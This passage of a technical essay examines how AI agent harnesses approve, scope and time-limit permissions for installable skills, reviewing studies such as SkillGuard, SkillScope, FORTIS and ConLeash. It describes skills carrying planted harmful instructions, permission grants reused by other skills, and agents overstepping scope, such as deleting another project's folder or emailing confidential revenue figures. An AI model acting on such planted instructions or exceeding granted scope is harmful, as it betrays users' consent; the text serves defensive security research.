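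Each time users approve loading `meeting-report`, they therefore do so before seeing the five actions that follow. This is tolerable if the harness asks again before the upload, because the user can then see the command and reconsider. Otherwise, approving the load is the user's last decision before the page goes live. Anthropic says that Claude Code's permission prompts offer a lasting approval only when they can show everything it would allow, which is a sensible rule. A prompt about loading free-form instructions couldn't meet that standard even for a single use, because it couldn't show all the steps that follow.

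### Instructions that stay after the task

Loaded instructions usually outlast the task the user approved them for, though Google's documentation is inconsistent on this point. *Activate skill tool (`activate_skill`)* says the skill guides the agent until the task is complete, while Google's main page on skills says the guidance keeps its priority for the rest of the session. The second account fits the mechanism better, since Gemini CLI adds the instructions to the conversation history and Google describes no step that removes them. Google's Antigravity tutorial describes releasing a skill's context immediately after use, which would avoid the problem if it works as described.

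Suppose the user has the agent publish minutes of Tuesday's meeting and, an hour later in the same session, asks it to tidy up notes from a private talk with a colleague. If the model decides that the publishing steps apply here too, it can follow them without loading the skill again, so the harness doesn't prompt the user for approval. Two uses in each of 100 sessions could therefore produce between 100 and 200 activation prompts, depending on how often the model reloads the skill for the second request.

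Long conversations don't reliably remove a skill's text from the context either. When a conversation outgrows the context window, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and re-attaches the skills used in it, most recent first. It keeps up to 5,000 tokens of each skill, within a shared limit of 25,000. That is enough to keep about twelve SKILL.md files of the average length in *Inside the Skill Market* whole. A skill in Claude Code can also define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs whenever a certain event occurs, such as a file edit. Hooks become active when the agent loads the skill and stay active until the session ends, whether or not the model is still following the skill's instructions.

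Any permissions that came with the skill can lapse much sooner; in Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` exemption ends with the user's next message. The model may also follow a skill in its first response and then stop, even though the text is still in context, a problem that Anthropic's troubleshooting advice covers. So the old publishing steps might have no effect on the private notes, but the user has no way of knowing and was never asked about it.

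Running the skill in a separate context deals with this more directly. If the skill's header includes `context: fork`, Claude Code gives the instructions to a subagent, which has its own conversation and returns only the result to the main one. VS Code has an experimental version, which Microsoft recommends for skills that shouldn't influence the main agent beyond their final output. Using a separate context makes the approval match the task much more closely. In Claude Code, however, the subagent can't see the earlier conversation, so a request for "the report we discussed" would fail. If the subagent runs in the background, the usual rewind command also won't undo all of its file edits.

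### A style guide, a deployment and a skill fetched on first need

Invocation approval is much more useful for some skills than for others. A style guide tells the agent how to write and gives it nothing to run. Anthropic calls this reference content, and Claude Code lets authors hide such a skill from the user's command menu while leaving it available to the model. Asking the user to approve each use achieves little, because the worst likely outcome of loading the guide at the wrong time is a letter in the wrong house style, which the user can see and correct. The persistence of its text is an advantage, because a style should hold for the whole document. A malicious style guide could do more harm, but its approval prompt would look just like an honest one's, so the way to catch it is to inspect the file before installation.

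A deployment skill releases a new version of a program to its users, so the person approving it is mainly deciding when to release. Anthropic's reason for making such skills user-only is that "You don't want Claude deciding to deploy because your code looks ready." Even a bare name and description tell the user essentially what the skill will do, and typing `/deploy` is strong evidence that they want it done. But the agent runs the tests after loading the skill, so a user who wants to see the results before deciding needs a confirmation step just before the release.

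Authors also can't count on every harness to honour the user-only setting. The field isn't part of the shared skill format, and claude.ai rejects uploads that contain it. Codex has its own version, `allow_implicit_invocation: false`, in a separate file. In *`disable-model-invocation: true` ignored in `.agents/skills/`*, a forum thread for the code editor Cursor, users report that the agent loaded skills on its own despite the field. Users who rely on the field may want to test it with a harmless skill first.

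When an agent fetches a skill in the middle of a task, installing the skill and using it are no longer clearly separate steps. Stream's *Security and trust* describes an example. Stream sells chat and activity-feed services to app developers, and its skills come in packs for different platforms. A router works out which pack a task needs and, if the pack isn't there, fetches it from Stream's repository with a `getstream skills` command. For most packs, including those for web, Android and Swift apps, the agent doesn't ask first. It asks once for the Flutter pack, which covers Google's toolkit for building apps.

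With the silent packs, the user's decision to install Stream's skills has to serve as approval for files they have never seen and that may not have existed then. This is fairly reasonable, because the packs come from the same publisher and contain only text and data, apart from one short script that reads sample data for a migration. A harness that requires approval for shell commands may also stop the fetch and show the command.

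The single question for Flutter has a different weakness, because one answer decides both whether to use the pack now and whether to keep it. The user can judge whether the pack suits the app they are building, but they are waiting for the build and unlikely to read the files. If they say yes, the pack also stays on the machine for later tasks, and the router won't prompt the user again because the pack is already installed. A prompt could separate the two decisions by offering to use the pack for this task only.

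Stream takes implied consent further once a build begins. The agent announces its plan and treats the request to build as agreement to the tools involved, which can include a browser-testing program with a download of about 120 MB. It does ask before creating, changing or deleting anything in the user's Stream app, and waits for a yes. Stream's skills are almost entirely written instructions, so this pause presumably depends on the model following them, whereas the Gemini CLI program itself blocks the skill until the user answers.

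## Approving a skill's declared capabilities

A capability declaration is a list of what a skill needs, which the author ships with the skill. With this list, a prompt about loading the skill could show the user more. For `meeting-report`, the list would include reading files, running a Python script and publishing pages with the saved login. The user could compare it with the task, and the harness could block anything not on the list. Phone apps use the same idea when they ask for access to the camera or contacts.

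Most agent skills do not declare their capabilities. The closest field to such a declaration in the skill format, `allowed-tools`, removes approval prompts but does not change what the agent can do.

### Four jobs for one line

Suppose the `meeting-report` skill's author wants to add a line about `teamsite publish` to the skill's header. The line could serve any of four purposes.

| Job | What the line would mean | Effect on the upload |
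| :- | :- | :- |
| Describe a need | The skill requires the `teamsite` command | None |
| Request a permission | The skill would like to publish pages | No upload until the user agrees |
| Pre-approve an action | The agent may publish without asking | Upload without a prompt |
| Restrict the skill | The agent may not publish | The harness refuses the upload |

The shared skill format has one field for describing what a skill needs and another for pre-approving actions, but no field for requesting a permission or restricting a skill.

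A skill declares its requirements, such as software or network access, in `compatibility`, a free-text field of up to 500 characters. Claude Code accepts this field but does nothing with it. A second field, `allowed-tools`, is defined in the Agent Skills standard as a list of tools "pre-approved to run". According to the standard, support for this field varies between products.

Under the current English documentation, an agent can still use tools missing from a skill's `allowed-tools` list, although the field's name suggests a limit. A Traditional Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation presented the list as a restriction. Its example, `safe-file-reader`, listed three tools for reading and searching files and promised read-only access. Under the current English rules, an agent following that skill could still edit files or run commands, with the usual prompts if the user's permission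 mode shows any.

### How products read `allowed-tools`

In Claude Code, the tools a skill lists can run without a permission prompt for one turn, and every other tool stays callable. A skill's author can limit this exemption to a single script, as in Anthropic's example of a chart skill that pre-approves one script by its exact path inside the skill's folder. But the rule only determines which file runs, and a script can do anything a program on that machine can do.

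Taking tools away requires a different field, `disallowed-tools`, which removes the listed tools until the user's next message. This field is a Claude Code extension to the shared format. An author might use it to keep a background job from stopping to ask questions, but it offers no protection against a dishonest author, who can leave it out.

A user who wants a limit that no skill can lift needs a deny rule in the permission settings. According to Anthropic, its Agent SDK, a library for building agents on top of Claude Code, applies deny rules before the permission mode and any allow rule. A matching deny rule blocks the tool even in the mode that bypasses all other permission checks.

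Organisations can also turn off skill pre-approvals with the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting. Claude Code then ignores `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills and subjects those tools to the organisation's rules and the normal prompt. Leaving a folder untrusted does not turn off pre-approvals.

Anthropic has changed how the field works in the SDK. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK* said that the field had no effect there and that developers should list approved tools in their own code. By November, Anthropic described the skill's header as one of two places to pre-approve tools in an SDK session. Developers who learned the earlier rule may be running skills whose headers they never checked.

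The change matters most for agents that run unattended. In `dontAsk` mode, the SDK denies any tool call that no rule or mode has approved, so a line in a skill's header would presumably determine whether the agent can use the tool at all. When a user is present, the same line only saves them from having to approve the call.

Other products treat the field differently. In Docker's agent, `allowed-tools` can restrict the tools that a skill inherits when it runs in a separate context. Dreadnode, an AI security company, treats the list as advice to the model and doesn't enforce it. A user therefore can't tell from the line `allowed-tools: Read` alone what they are agreeing to. It could remove an approval prompt in one product, remove every tool except Read in another, and only advise the model in a third. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the standard "quite heavily under-specified"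 the day after its release, and the differences in how products treat this field support his criticism.

### What published skills declare

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the capabilities skill authors list with what their skills can do. In July and August 2026, the researchers scanned 6,309 listings from the marketplaces skillsmp (3,947) and ClawHub (2,362). A language model read every file in each skill's folder and recorded the capabilities it found evidence of. The researchers also ran all but three skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that logs what a program does.

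| Capability | Share of listings with evidence of it |
| :- | :- |
| Running shell commands | about 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Reaching credentials | 13% |

These shares describe what the files would allow, which is much more than the skills did when run. Only 518 listings, about one in twelve, used a shell in the sandbox, although half could have. A single run covers few of the paths through a skill, so the share that uses a shell in normal use is probably between one in twelve and half.

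Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 (about 13%) had anything in `allowed-tools`. Pandey and colleagues compared those 770 lists with the model's findings for five classes of capability. They found that 457 lists (59%) left out at least one class that the files could use, 304 (39%) included one that nothing in the files seemed to need, and 157 had both faults. The other 166 lists (22%) matched the files.

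ClawHub authors filled in the field more often than skillsmp authors (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of their lists were too short, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The marketplaces contributed almost equal numbers of lists (388 and 382), so the overall 59% is roughly the midpoint between two very different rates and would change with a different mix.

The sample comes from the middle of the popularity range and leaves out the most popular skills and those nobody uses. One publisher accounts for 266 of the listings. The results therefore don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

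The capability labels are also hard for outsiders to check, because Metano Labs, which owns the scanner and employs three of the five researchers, keeps its rubric and prompts private. The team read 140 listings in full by hand, but they were looking for malicious skills the scanner had missed, which doesn't test whether it was right about network access. The low rate of declaration is the firmest of these results, because counting empty fields takes no judgement, whereas the 59% depends on how a model applied the private rubric to each folder.

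### Why phone apps ask for too much and skills list too little

Earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found the opposite error, with developers asking for more permissions than their products needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to enforcement. An Android app can't use a protected resource it hasn't requested. A developer who forgets a request soon finds that a feature doesn't work, while one who requests too much may never notice. A skill can run shell commands even if its developer hasn't declared the shell, so nothing prompts the developer to correct the omission.

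"Understating" is a slightly unfair word for leaving a command out, because the field pre-approves what it lists. Suppose `meeting-report` pre-approves `Read` but not `teamsite publish`. Pandey and colleagues would count that list as too short, because the skill's files can publish, but the user still gets a prompt before the upload. Adding the command would make the list more accurate and remove that prompt.

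Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that only the overlong lists change what happens in a session, because they remove prompts for tools that the skill has no evident use for. The extra tools in the sample were mostly for reading files, which some harnesses allow without asking anyway, so the practical harm may be smaller than the 39% suggests.

The list of what a skill uses and the list of actions exempt from prompts need separate fields. Four proposals in the standard's repository would add fields for environment access, credentials, capabilities or required permissions. If harnesses enforced those fields, skill authors would have the same incentives as Android developers and would probably request more access than their skills need.

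Pandey and colleagues suggest that the list could also come from a marketplace or an independent assessor instead of the skill's author. The assessor would derive a profile from the skill's files, tie it to the version inspected and sign it. They haven't built this. A profile for `meeting-report` would list shell execution, file access, use of a credential and network upload, even if the author hadn't mentioned them. Reviewers could also use profiles to look for combinations of capabilities. Half the listings in the sample had shell access, but only 397, about 6%, had both credential access and a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues think that group is small enough to read by hand.

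### Holding a skill to its declaration

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built a system in which a declaration does restrict the skill. It borrows from Android, where each app ships with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it requests. A SkillGuard manifest for `meeting-report` might look like this:

```json
{
  "skill_metadata": { "name": "meeting-report" },
  "permissions": [
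    { "capability": "file.read", "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
    { "capability": "file.write", "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
    { "capability": "shell.execute", "effect": "allow" },
    { "capability": "web.post", "effect": "confirm",
      "fallback_msg": "Publish this report?" }
  ]
}
```

Each entry names a capability and an effect, which can be allow, confirm or deny. Constraints narrow the entry, here by keeping file access inside the project. The system then works as follows:

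1. When a session starts, SkillGuard loads a set of default permissions for the workspace. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the entries from its manifest.
2. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the product's own tool name into one of its standard capabilities. The same manifest can therefore work in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, although their tools have different names.
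3. SkillGuard looks for a matching entry and checks its constraints against the details of the call.
4. If the effect is allow, the call goes ahead, and if it is deny, SkillGuard blocks it. If the effect is confirm, the user can refuse, agree once, or agree for the rest of the session.
5. For a shell command, a second model reads the command and any project scripts that it refers to. It lists the capabilities they would use, and SkillGuard checks each of those against the policy too. If the analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

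The fifth step addresses the main weakness of skill permissions, which is that permission to run a shell covers nearly everything else. If a later version of `extract_items.py` also installed a software package, the command line would look the same, but the second model should detect the installation, which no entry in the manifest covers. The check depends on how accurately that model interprets the script. It also adds to token use, and SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average.

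A manifest also needs a vocabulary that covers what skills do. Pan and colleagues tested theirs on 1,260 skills from skillsmp, taking the ten most-starred and ten random ones from each of 63 categories. Two of the researchers read every skill and noted each thing it told the agent to act on, such as a file, a web page or a secret. They found 1,408 such mentions in 784 of the skills, and the vocabulary had a term for all but one. This is good evidence that the terms exist, but it doesn't show that skill authors would choose the right ones, and the mismatches on ClawHub give some reason to doubt that they would.

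### What the manifests prevented

To test enforcement, the researchers took 50 cases from a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with copies containing a harmful instruction. The instruction blended in with the rest of the skill in one set of copies and stood out in the other. They ran each copy in three harnesses, with and without SkillGuard.

| Outcome | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
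| :- | :- | :- |
| Blended-in attack succeeded | 53 of 150 (35.3%) | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| Obvious attack succeeded | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 27 of 150 (18.0%) |
| Agent completed the legitimate task | 108 of 124 (87.1%) | 100 of 124 (80.6%) |

SkillGuard prevented roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. All eight tasks lost with SkillGuard were in Codex CLI, where completions fell from 40 to 32 out of 41. Pan and colleagues call this decrease slight, but a Codex user would have lost a fifth of the tasks that previously worked. They suggest the manifests sometimes lacked a permission that Codex needed for legitimate work. The task figures come from runs with the blended-in copies, so they don't show how often SkillGuard would obstruct a clean skill.

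No users took part in the experiment. Pan and colleagues approved every request that a manifest declared, so the experiment tests declarations and provides no evidence about human judgement. The researchers argue that the results understate the protection, because a real user might refuse a suspicious request. The results could also overstate it, because SkillGuard blocked undeclared actions outright in the experiment, but its design also allows for asking the user, who might approve them.

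The manifests were also better than most users could expect. Two researchers independently wrote each one after inspecting the safe version of the skill, then resolved their differences. Manifests written by busy or dishonest authors would presumably prevent less.

The models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small, and results could differ in either direction with stronger ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out only 5 of the 100 attacks even without SkillGuard, so there was little to prevent. Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to caution and partly to the model's failure to finish complicated tasks, and a stronger model would finish more of them.

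Many of the attacks that got through needed only permissions that the manifest already granted. A skill for sending email needs permission to send email, and that permission covers messages the user didn't want as well as those they did. Pan and colleagues recommend finer constraints, such as a list of web addresses that a skill may contact. Such a list would keep `meeting-report` from uploading anywhere except the team site, but it wouldn't stop the skill from uploading the June minutes there, where they shouldn't go.

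### Permissions that fit one task and exceed another

The June problem comes from the combination of an action and a request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, define excessive privilege in those terms. For an action *a* and a user's request *p*:

OverPriv(*a*, *p*) = Sensitive(*a*) and (not Auth(*a*, *p*) or Unnec(*a*, *p*))

Sensitive(*a*) is true for actions such as sending data out, running commands, reading sensitive data and making lasting changes. Auth(*a*, *p*) is true if the request authorises the action, including where the data goes. Unnec(*a*, *p*) is true if the agent could complete the task without the action. A sensitive action is therefore excessive if the user didn't authorise it or the task didn't need it.

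Their example is a skill for analysing a code repository, which collects details of the user's machine and sends a report to a server. If the user asks for an analysis that includes the machine's details and a synchronised report, both steps are appropriate. If the user asks only for a local summary of recent changes, the same two steps exceed the request, even though the skill's files are identical.

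The tool SkillScope first maps a skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of actions and marks the actions that look out of place. It then generates requests that would lead the agent to each marked action. For each request, it runs the skill twice, once as written and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

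Wu and colleagues ran this tool on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. On 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of which had excessive actions, the tool had an F1 score of 94.53%, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The proportion of skills with excessive actions is much lower in the marketplaces, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the 6,590 than the test suggests.

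By this definition, `meeting-report` goes too far in March as well as June. If the user asks for "minutes of the planning meeting", the agent can produce them without the upload, so the upload is unnecessary. A user who installed the skill because it publishes would disagree. Under the definition, only the current request can authorise an action, and a standing wish that the user expressed by choosing the skill doesn't count. That seems too strict for routine work, although it gives the right answer in June.

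The tool rewrites the skill so that a sensitive action happens only when the request calls for it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this reduced the number of excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task. When the action comes from an instruction, the new condition is a sentence in SKILL.md, so its effect depends on the model interpreting it correctly.

A skill's declaration has to cover every task the skill might serve, so it grants more than most of them need. The manifest for `meeting-report` needs an entry for publishing because some requests call for it. Setting that entry to `confirm` at least lets the user decide whether to publish once the request is known.

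### Models that choose more than they need

When several skills or tools could do a job, the model often picks one with more power than the job requires. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. Each area had 20 skills and more than 50 tools, which the researchers ranked on five levels, from only viewing data to bulk or administrative control. The models saw ordinary descriptions without the ranks. Many requests had both a narrow solution and a broader one.

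In the first test, the models had to pick one skill for each of 600 requests. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, usually by choosing a skill with a higher rank than necessary. In the second test, which had 1,543 requests, the models received an assigned skill, its full instructions, and every tool in that area. They went beyond the narrowest sufficient set of tools on 44% to 61% of requests. Failure rates reached 92% when a broader tool was more convenient, for example because it required fewer details.

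FORTIS probably makes models look worse than they are in everyday use. The researchers built the overlaps deliberately, and in the skill-selection test nobody told the models to prefer the narrower option. In the second test, a single tool outside the smallest set counted as excessive, even if harmless. The models named tools without running them, and several of the companies have since released stronger models.

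Still, the models in the second test had read a document that set out the skill's limits, and they often chose tools outside them. A list that serves only as advice to the model, as in Dreadnode's product, is therefore a weak restriction, and something outside the model has to enforce the limit. The first test also suggests that if a user has approved one skill that reads email and another that manages the whole mailbox, the agent may use the second for jobs that the first could do. Both declarations could be accurate, and SkillGuard would allow the calls because the loaded skill declares them.

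### The influence of instructions

A manifest lists operations on things like files and web addresses, but much of a skill's effect lies outside those operations. Pan and colleagues distinguish a skill's actions from its influence on the context in which the model reasons. Their vocabulary includes a permission for loading outside content into that context, but it has no entry for what that content leads the model to believe or prefer.

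The contract-review skill that leaves automatic renewal out of its summaries only reads and writes files, so a manifest listing those two capabilities would be complete. In some of the attacks that SkillGuard missed, the harm similarly lay in what the agent wrote in a document it had permission to edit.

A skill's author could add a line describing the influence, such as "omits standard terms from summaries". But someone has to decide which instructions need a line, and the contract skill's author may sincerely consider automatic renewal too ordinary to mention. An independent assessor would face the same choice without knowing the user's circumstances, and the renewal clause may be the most important sentence in the contract for a tenant who plans to move out next year.

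## Approvals that last for a turn, a session or longer

When a manifest entry is set to `confirm`, the harness prompts the user for approval before `meeting-report` publishes a page. If the user approves, the harness needs a rule for how long that approval lasts.

A recorded permission, or grant, has a scope, a holder and a duration. The scope is what it allows, such as uploads to one site. The holder is whoever may use it, which could be the whole agent or a single skill. The duration is how long it stays in force. These vary independently, so a grant that lasts for years may only allow uploading one file to one address. A button labelled "Always allow" specifies only the duration, so the user has to guess the scope and the holder.

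| Duration | Example | What ends the grant |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One action | "Allow once" at a prompt | The tool call finishes |
| One turn | `allowed-tools` in Claude Code | The user sends another message |
| One session | "Allow this session" in SkillGuard | The session ends |
| One project | A rule in the project's settings file | Somebody deletes the rule |
| All time | Approval of an installed skill | Somebody removes the skill |

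A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. A project grant stops applying when the user works elsewhere and applies again when they return. It doesn't limit what a tool can reach, though it's easy to assume it does. Li, Khabra and colleagues point out in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) that a rule that always allows a search tool in `/project/sales/` applies only when the agent is working there. Once the tool runs, it can still search the whole home directory.

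All five grants end with an event rather than after a set time, so a session grant might last ten minutes or a week. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them dynamically or let them expire over time.

### Permission for one turn in Claude Code

Suppose the author of `meeting-report` has pre-approved `teamsite publish` in the skill's header, and the user works in manual mode.

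1. At 10:00 the user asks for minutes of Tuesday's meeting. The model invokes the skill, which starts the grant, and the agent uploads the page without a prompt.
2. At 10:05 the user asks for a different title. That message ends the grant, although the skill's five steps stay in the conversation. If the agent uploads the corrected page, the user gets a prompt.
3. At 10:20 the user asks for minutes of another meeting. If the model invokes the skill again, the grant returns for that turn. If the model just follows the steps it already has, the user gets a prompt before the upload.

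*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 agent systems and 51 papers, uses Claude Code to illustrate that instructions and permissions can have different lifetimes. Separate lifetimes make sense because old instructions are often still useful, while an old permission that still applies removes a check. But the user can't predict whether a permission prompt will appear later, because that depends on whether the model reloads the skill.

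A turn can also be long. An agent that works for three hours on one message keeps the grant for three hours. Since the model can normally invoke skills itself, it can renew the grant without the user deciding again.

Anthropic advises users who want pre-approval for a whole session to add an allow rule to their permission settings. A rule for `teamsite publish` would remove the prompts at 10:05 and 10:20. It would also apply before the agent loads `meeting-report`, and to uploads unrelated to the skill, because the rule gives permission to the agent rather than to the skill.

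How long such a rule lasts depends on where it is set. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a developer can pass an allow rule to a single run or write it into the project's `.claude/settings.json`, which later runs in that project also read by default. A rule added to the file for a short task can therefore remain in effect after the task is finished. An ask rule overrides an allow rule, so a user can allow uploads in general and still require a prompt for one sensitive destination.

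### How SkillGuard keeps a session grant from growing

When a user answers a SkillGuard `confirm` prompt with "allow this session", SkillGuard adds an entry to the session's record with the same constraints as the entry that caused the prompt. If that entry limited file writes to the project folder, later writes inside the folder go ahead without a prompt, but the new grant doesn't cover writes outside it. Pan and colleagues designed it this way so that approving one task wouldn't give the skill unrestricted authority.

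Copying helps only if there is a constraint to copy. The manifest for `meeting-report` shown earlier has an entry for `web.post` with the message "Publish this report?" and no constraints. A user who answers "allow this session" has agreed to every web post until the session ends, although the question was about only one report. Adding the list of permitted web addresses that Pan and colleagues recommend would fix this.

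SkillGuard's records also have an optional expiry time, so a grant could end at five o'clock even if the session stayed open. However, the user can't request an expiry time through the prompt.

### The case for asking once per session

People usually open a session to do one job. The files, agent and risks usually change little during that job, so someone who approves an upload will probably approve the same upload again twenty minutes later. A second prompt takes time and gets people used to clicking without reading. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) criticise broad session grants but accept that a narrow, unchangeable grant will eventually stop a useful agent from finishing its work or bring back repeated prompts.

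This is a good argument when the questions are identical. How often they are is partly an empirical matter, and Li, Khabra and colleagues have some data on it. They collected 50 work sessions from six developers at two companies, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their count, 291 calls (about one in five, or nearly six per session) went beyond what the user's earlier consent would have covered, for example by writing to a different project's folder. In one session, an agent that had been working in project A deleted a folder in project B.

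So four in five calls involved nothing new to approve, which supports granting permission for longer than one action. But a grant tied only to a tool's name would have allowed all 291 crossings. The researchers decided what counted as a crossing, and the developers may have wanted many of them, so we can't tell from this figure how often a session grant leads to harm.

### A session that runs for days

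Suppose a user allows uploads on Monday and leaves the session open until Thursday. By then they may have forgotten the approval, and Claude Code may have loaded a newer version of the skill. Even though the session never ended, it is no longer safe to assume that the task and the risks have stayed the same.

An expiry time is a remedy that requires few prompts. If the grant ended each evening, the user would see one prompt a day, or four from Monday to Thursday. But an overnight job would stop partway if nobody were there to renew the permission, so a user may prefer a grant that ends when the job does.

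### A task that changes halfway

Even in a short session, the work can move from drafting to sending. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that finishes testing and starts to publish its changes. Its model, tools and skills stay the same, but the next action has more serious consequences.

Their proposed grant has a fixed ceiling *B*, the set of effects the user is willing to allow at all. At time *t*, the system may propose a set of active permissions, and the monitor keeps only those within the ceiling:

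*P*(*t*) = *P*proposed(*t*) ∩ *B*

The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it remains in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the next action is within *B*. For `meeting-report`, the ceiling might allow writing to the reports folder and uploading to the team site. The grant could remain in force after a correction to the title but be suspended when the user turns to a different meeting. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects can't exceed the ceilings the user has set, provided the monitor detects every relevant action, correctly assesses its possible effects and is beyond the agent's control.

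The proof does not show how a monitor would notice that the task has changed. A new command could signal the move from testing to publishing, but the move from the planning meeting to the meeting about redundancies involves the same commands with a different notes file. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that checking whether an action still fits the goal may require a judgement about meaning, and that such a check can refuse legitimate work.

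Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested a system called PORTICO on coding tasks, where the end of a step is easier to detect. In one example, an agent changing a timeout setting needs to edit a second source file, so PORTICO grants access to that file and withdraws it once the tests pass. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse such permissions after they were withdrawn. A comparison system that issued the same grants but never withdrew them allowed all ten, and the two systems did equally well on the tasks.

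Ten refusals out of ten mainly confirm that the mechanism works as designed, since someone had already specified which event should close each grant. Office work has fewer events as clear as a passing test, though a successful upload could be one. Permission to publish would then end when the page went live, and publishing the minutes of a second meeting would need new approval. PORTICO also reopens a closed grant only after a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval, whereas in Claude Code the model can restore a skill's pre-approval by invoking the skill again.

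### A grant that another skill uses

Suppose the user has allowed `teamsite publish` for the session while working with `meeting-report`. An hour later the agent loads another skill, `weekly-digest`, whose instructions include publishing a summary of everything in the notes folder. The command matches the existing grant, so the agent runs it without asking the user. The user had some reason to trust the author of `meeting-report` with uploads, but has not decided whether to trust the author of `weekly-digest` with them.

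This happens because the agent holds the grant. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes an agent steered by a skill as a possible confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A shorter duration reduces the chance that a second skill will load before the grant expires, but it doesn't change who can use the grant. Even Claude Code's one-turn exemption applies to the agent, so a second skill loaded in the same turn could presumably benefit from it.

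If `meeting-report` held the grant, the second skill would need its own. But the harness would have to know which skill caused each tool call, and that is hard when both skills' instructions are in the same conversation, because the model reads them together and doesn't reliably record which sentence led to which command. SkillGuard, as Pan and colleagues describe it, avoids the problem by checking an action against the whole session's permissions, so a user's session grant could serve a second skill there too.

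Running each skill in a subagent makes the holder of a permission easier to identify, provided the subagent doesn't simply inherit the main agent's permissions. In Anthropic's SDK, subagents inherit several of the main session's permission modes, including the one that bypasses most checks. When one skill delegates work to another, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) limits the child skill to the capabilities its parent holds. This stops permissions from growing along a chain of skills, but the parent can still pass on everything it has.

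Zhang and Zhang's approach needs no record of which skill caused a call. They treat the holder as the model together with its harness, including the loaded skills, so loading `weekly-digest` changes the holder and can suspend the grant. A harness can easily detect that change. But if every new skill suspended every grant, loading a style guide would bring back the upload prompt. To avoid this, the grant would need to list the kinds of skill that can be loaded without suspending it.

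### Offering a choice of scopes

Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash to give people a choice between a single approval and permission for everything a tool can do. It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to services such as email and file search. For each tool call, a language model fills in four labels:

φ = ⟨source, destination, sensitivity, effects⟩

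The source might be one file, its folder or the whole computer, and the effects might be reading, writing or deleting. ConLeash then uses fixed rules to compare the call with earlier approvals. If all four labels fall within those of an approved boundary, the call goes ahead, unless a more specific or overriding rule blocks it. If no approval covers the call, the user sees a prompt with several scopes. For example, the user can allow a search for prices in the current file or throughout `/project/sales/`. A later search of `/home/` falls outside both scopes and causes another prompt.

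In the 50 developer sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 boundary crossings. The researchers had labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so this result measures how consistently ConLeash applies that definition. ConLeash took an average of 4.69 seconds to label each call, but only 8.2 milliseconds to compare it with earlier approvals. The researchers expect caching to remove most of the labelling delay.

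The team also tested the prompts on 16 people, recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for a whole tool. The team varied the order and which tasks went with which prompts. The agent's actions were prerecorded, and in four of the six tasks the agent went beyond the request. In one, it sent a project update to the right people and then emailed confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

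Participants chose a scoped "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and a tool-wide "Always Allow" in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Fifteen of the 16 participants chose "Always Allow" more often with ConLeash. Fifteen preferred ConLeash to the ordinary prompts, and one had no preference.

Sixteen people are enough to show a direction this consistent. If the prompts made no difference and each person were equally likely to lean either way, a split of at least 15 to 1 would happen in only about one group in 2,000. The size of the difference is much less certain, and volunteers who use AI agents may not resemble other office workers. Participants may also have been more careful than usual, since one of the researchers watched each session over a video call. Thirteen had said beforehand that they use "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, yet as a group they rarely chose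 it under the ordinary system.

The study also doesn't establish that the scoped choices were right. Participants might have picked a scope because it described what they wanted or because they expected fewer interruptions, and the percentages don't show which. The study didn't compare durations either. ConLeash's rules can't express "allow for today", so participants who chose a narrower scope couldn't also choose a shorter grant.

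### One upload permission written two ways

Suppose the user has just approved the minutes of a planning meeting and wants no more upload prompts this session. One version of the grant lets `meeting-report` send files from the reports folder to the minutes page on the team site. The other gives the agent "network access". Both end with the session. Assuming the harness can enforce every part of the first grant, they would treat the session's later actions as follows:

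| Later action | Upload to one address | Network access |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `meeting-report` uploads a corrected title to the minutes page | Allowed | Allowed |
| `extract_items.py` downloads a new library | New prompt | Allowed |
| The agent emails the notes to a stranger | New prompt | Allowed |
| `weekly-digest` uploads a summary to the minutes page | New prompt | Allowed |
| `meeting-report` uploads the redundancy minutes to the minutes page | Allowed | Allowed |

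Broad wording like "network access" is easy to write and common in practice. Xia and colleagues describe an image-conversion skill for GitHub's Copilot that contains only one script but can pre-approve `shell`, which covers far more than that script. ConLeash's basic labels are also too coarse for the narrow grant because they put the entire public internet in one class, so ConLeash has to add a pattern naming the particular address.

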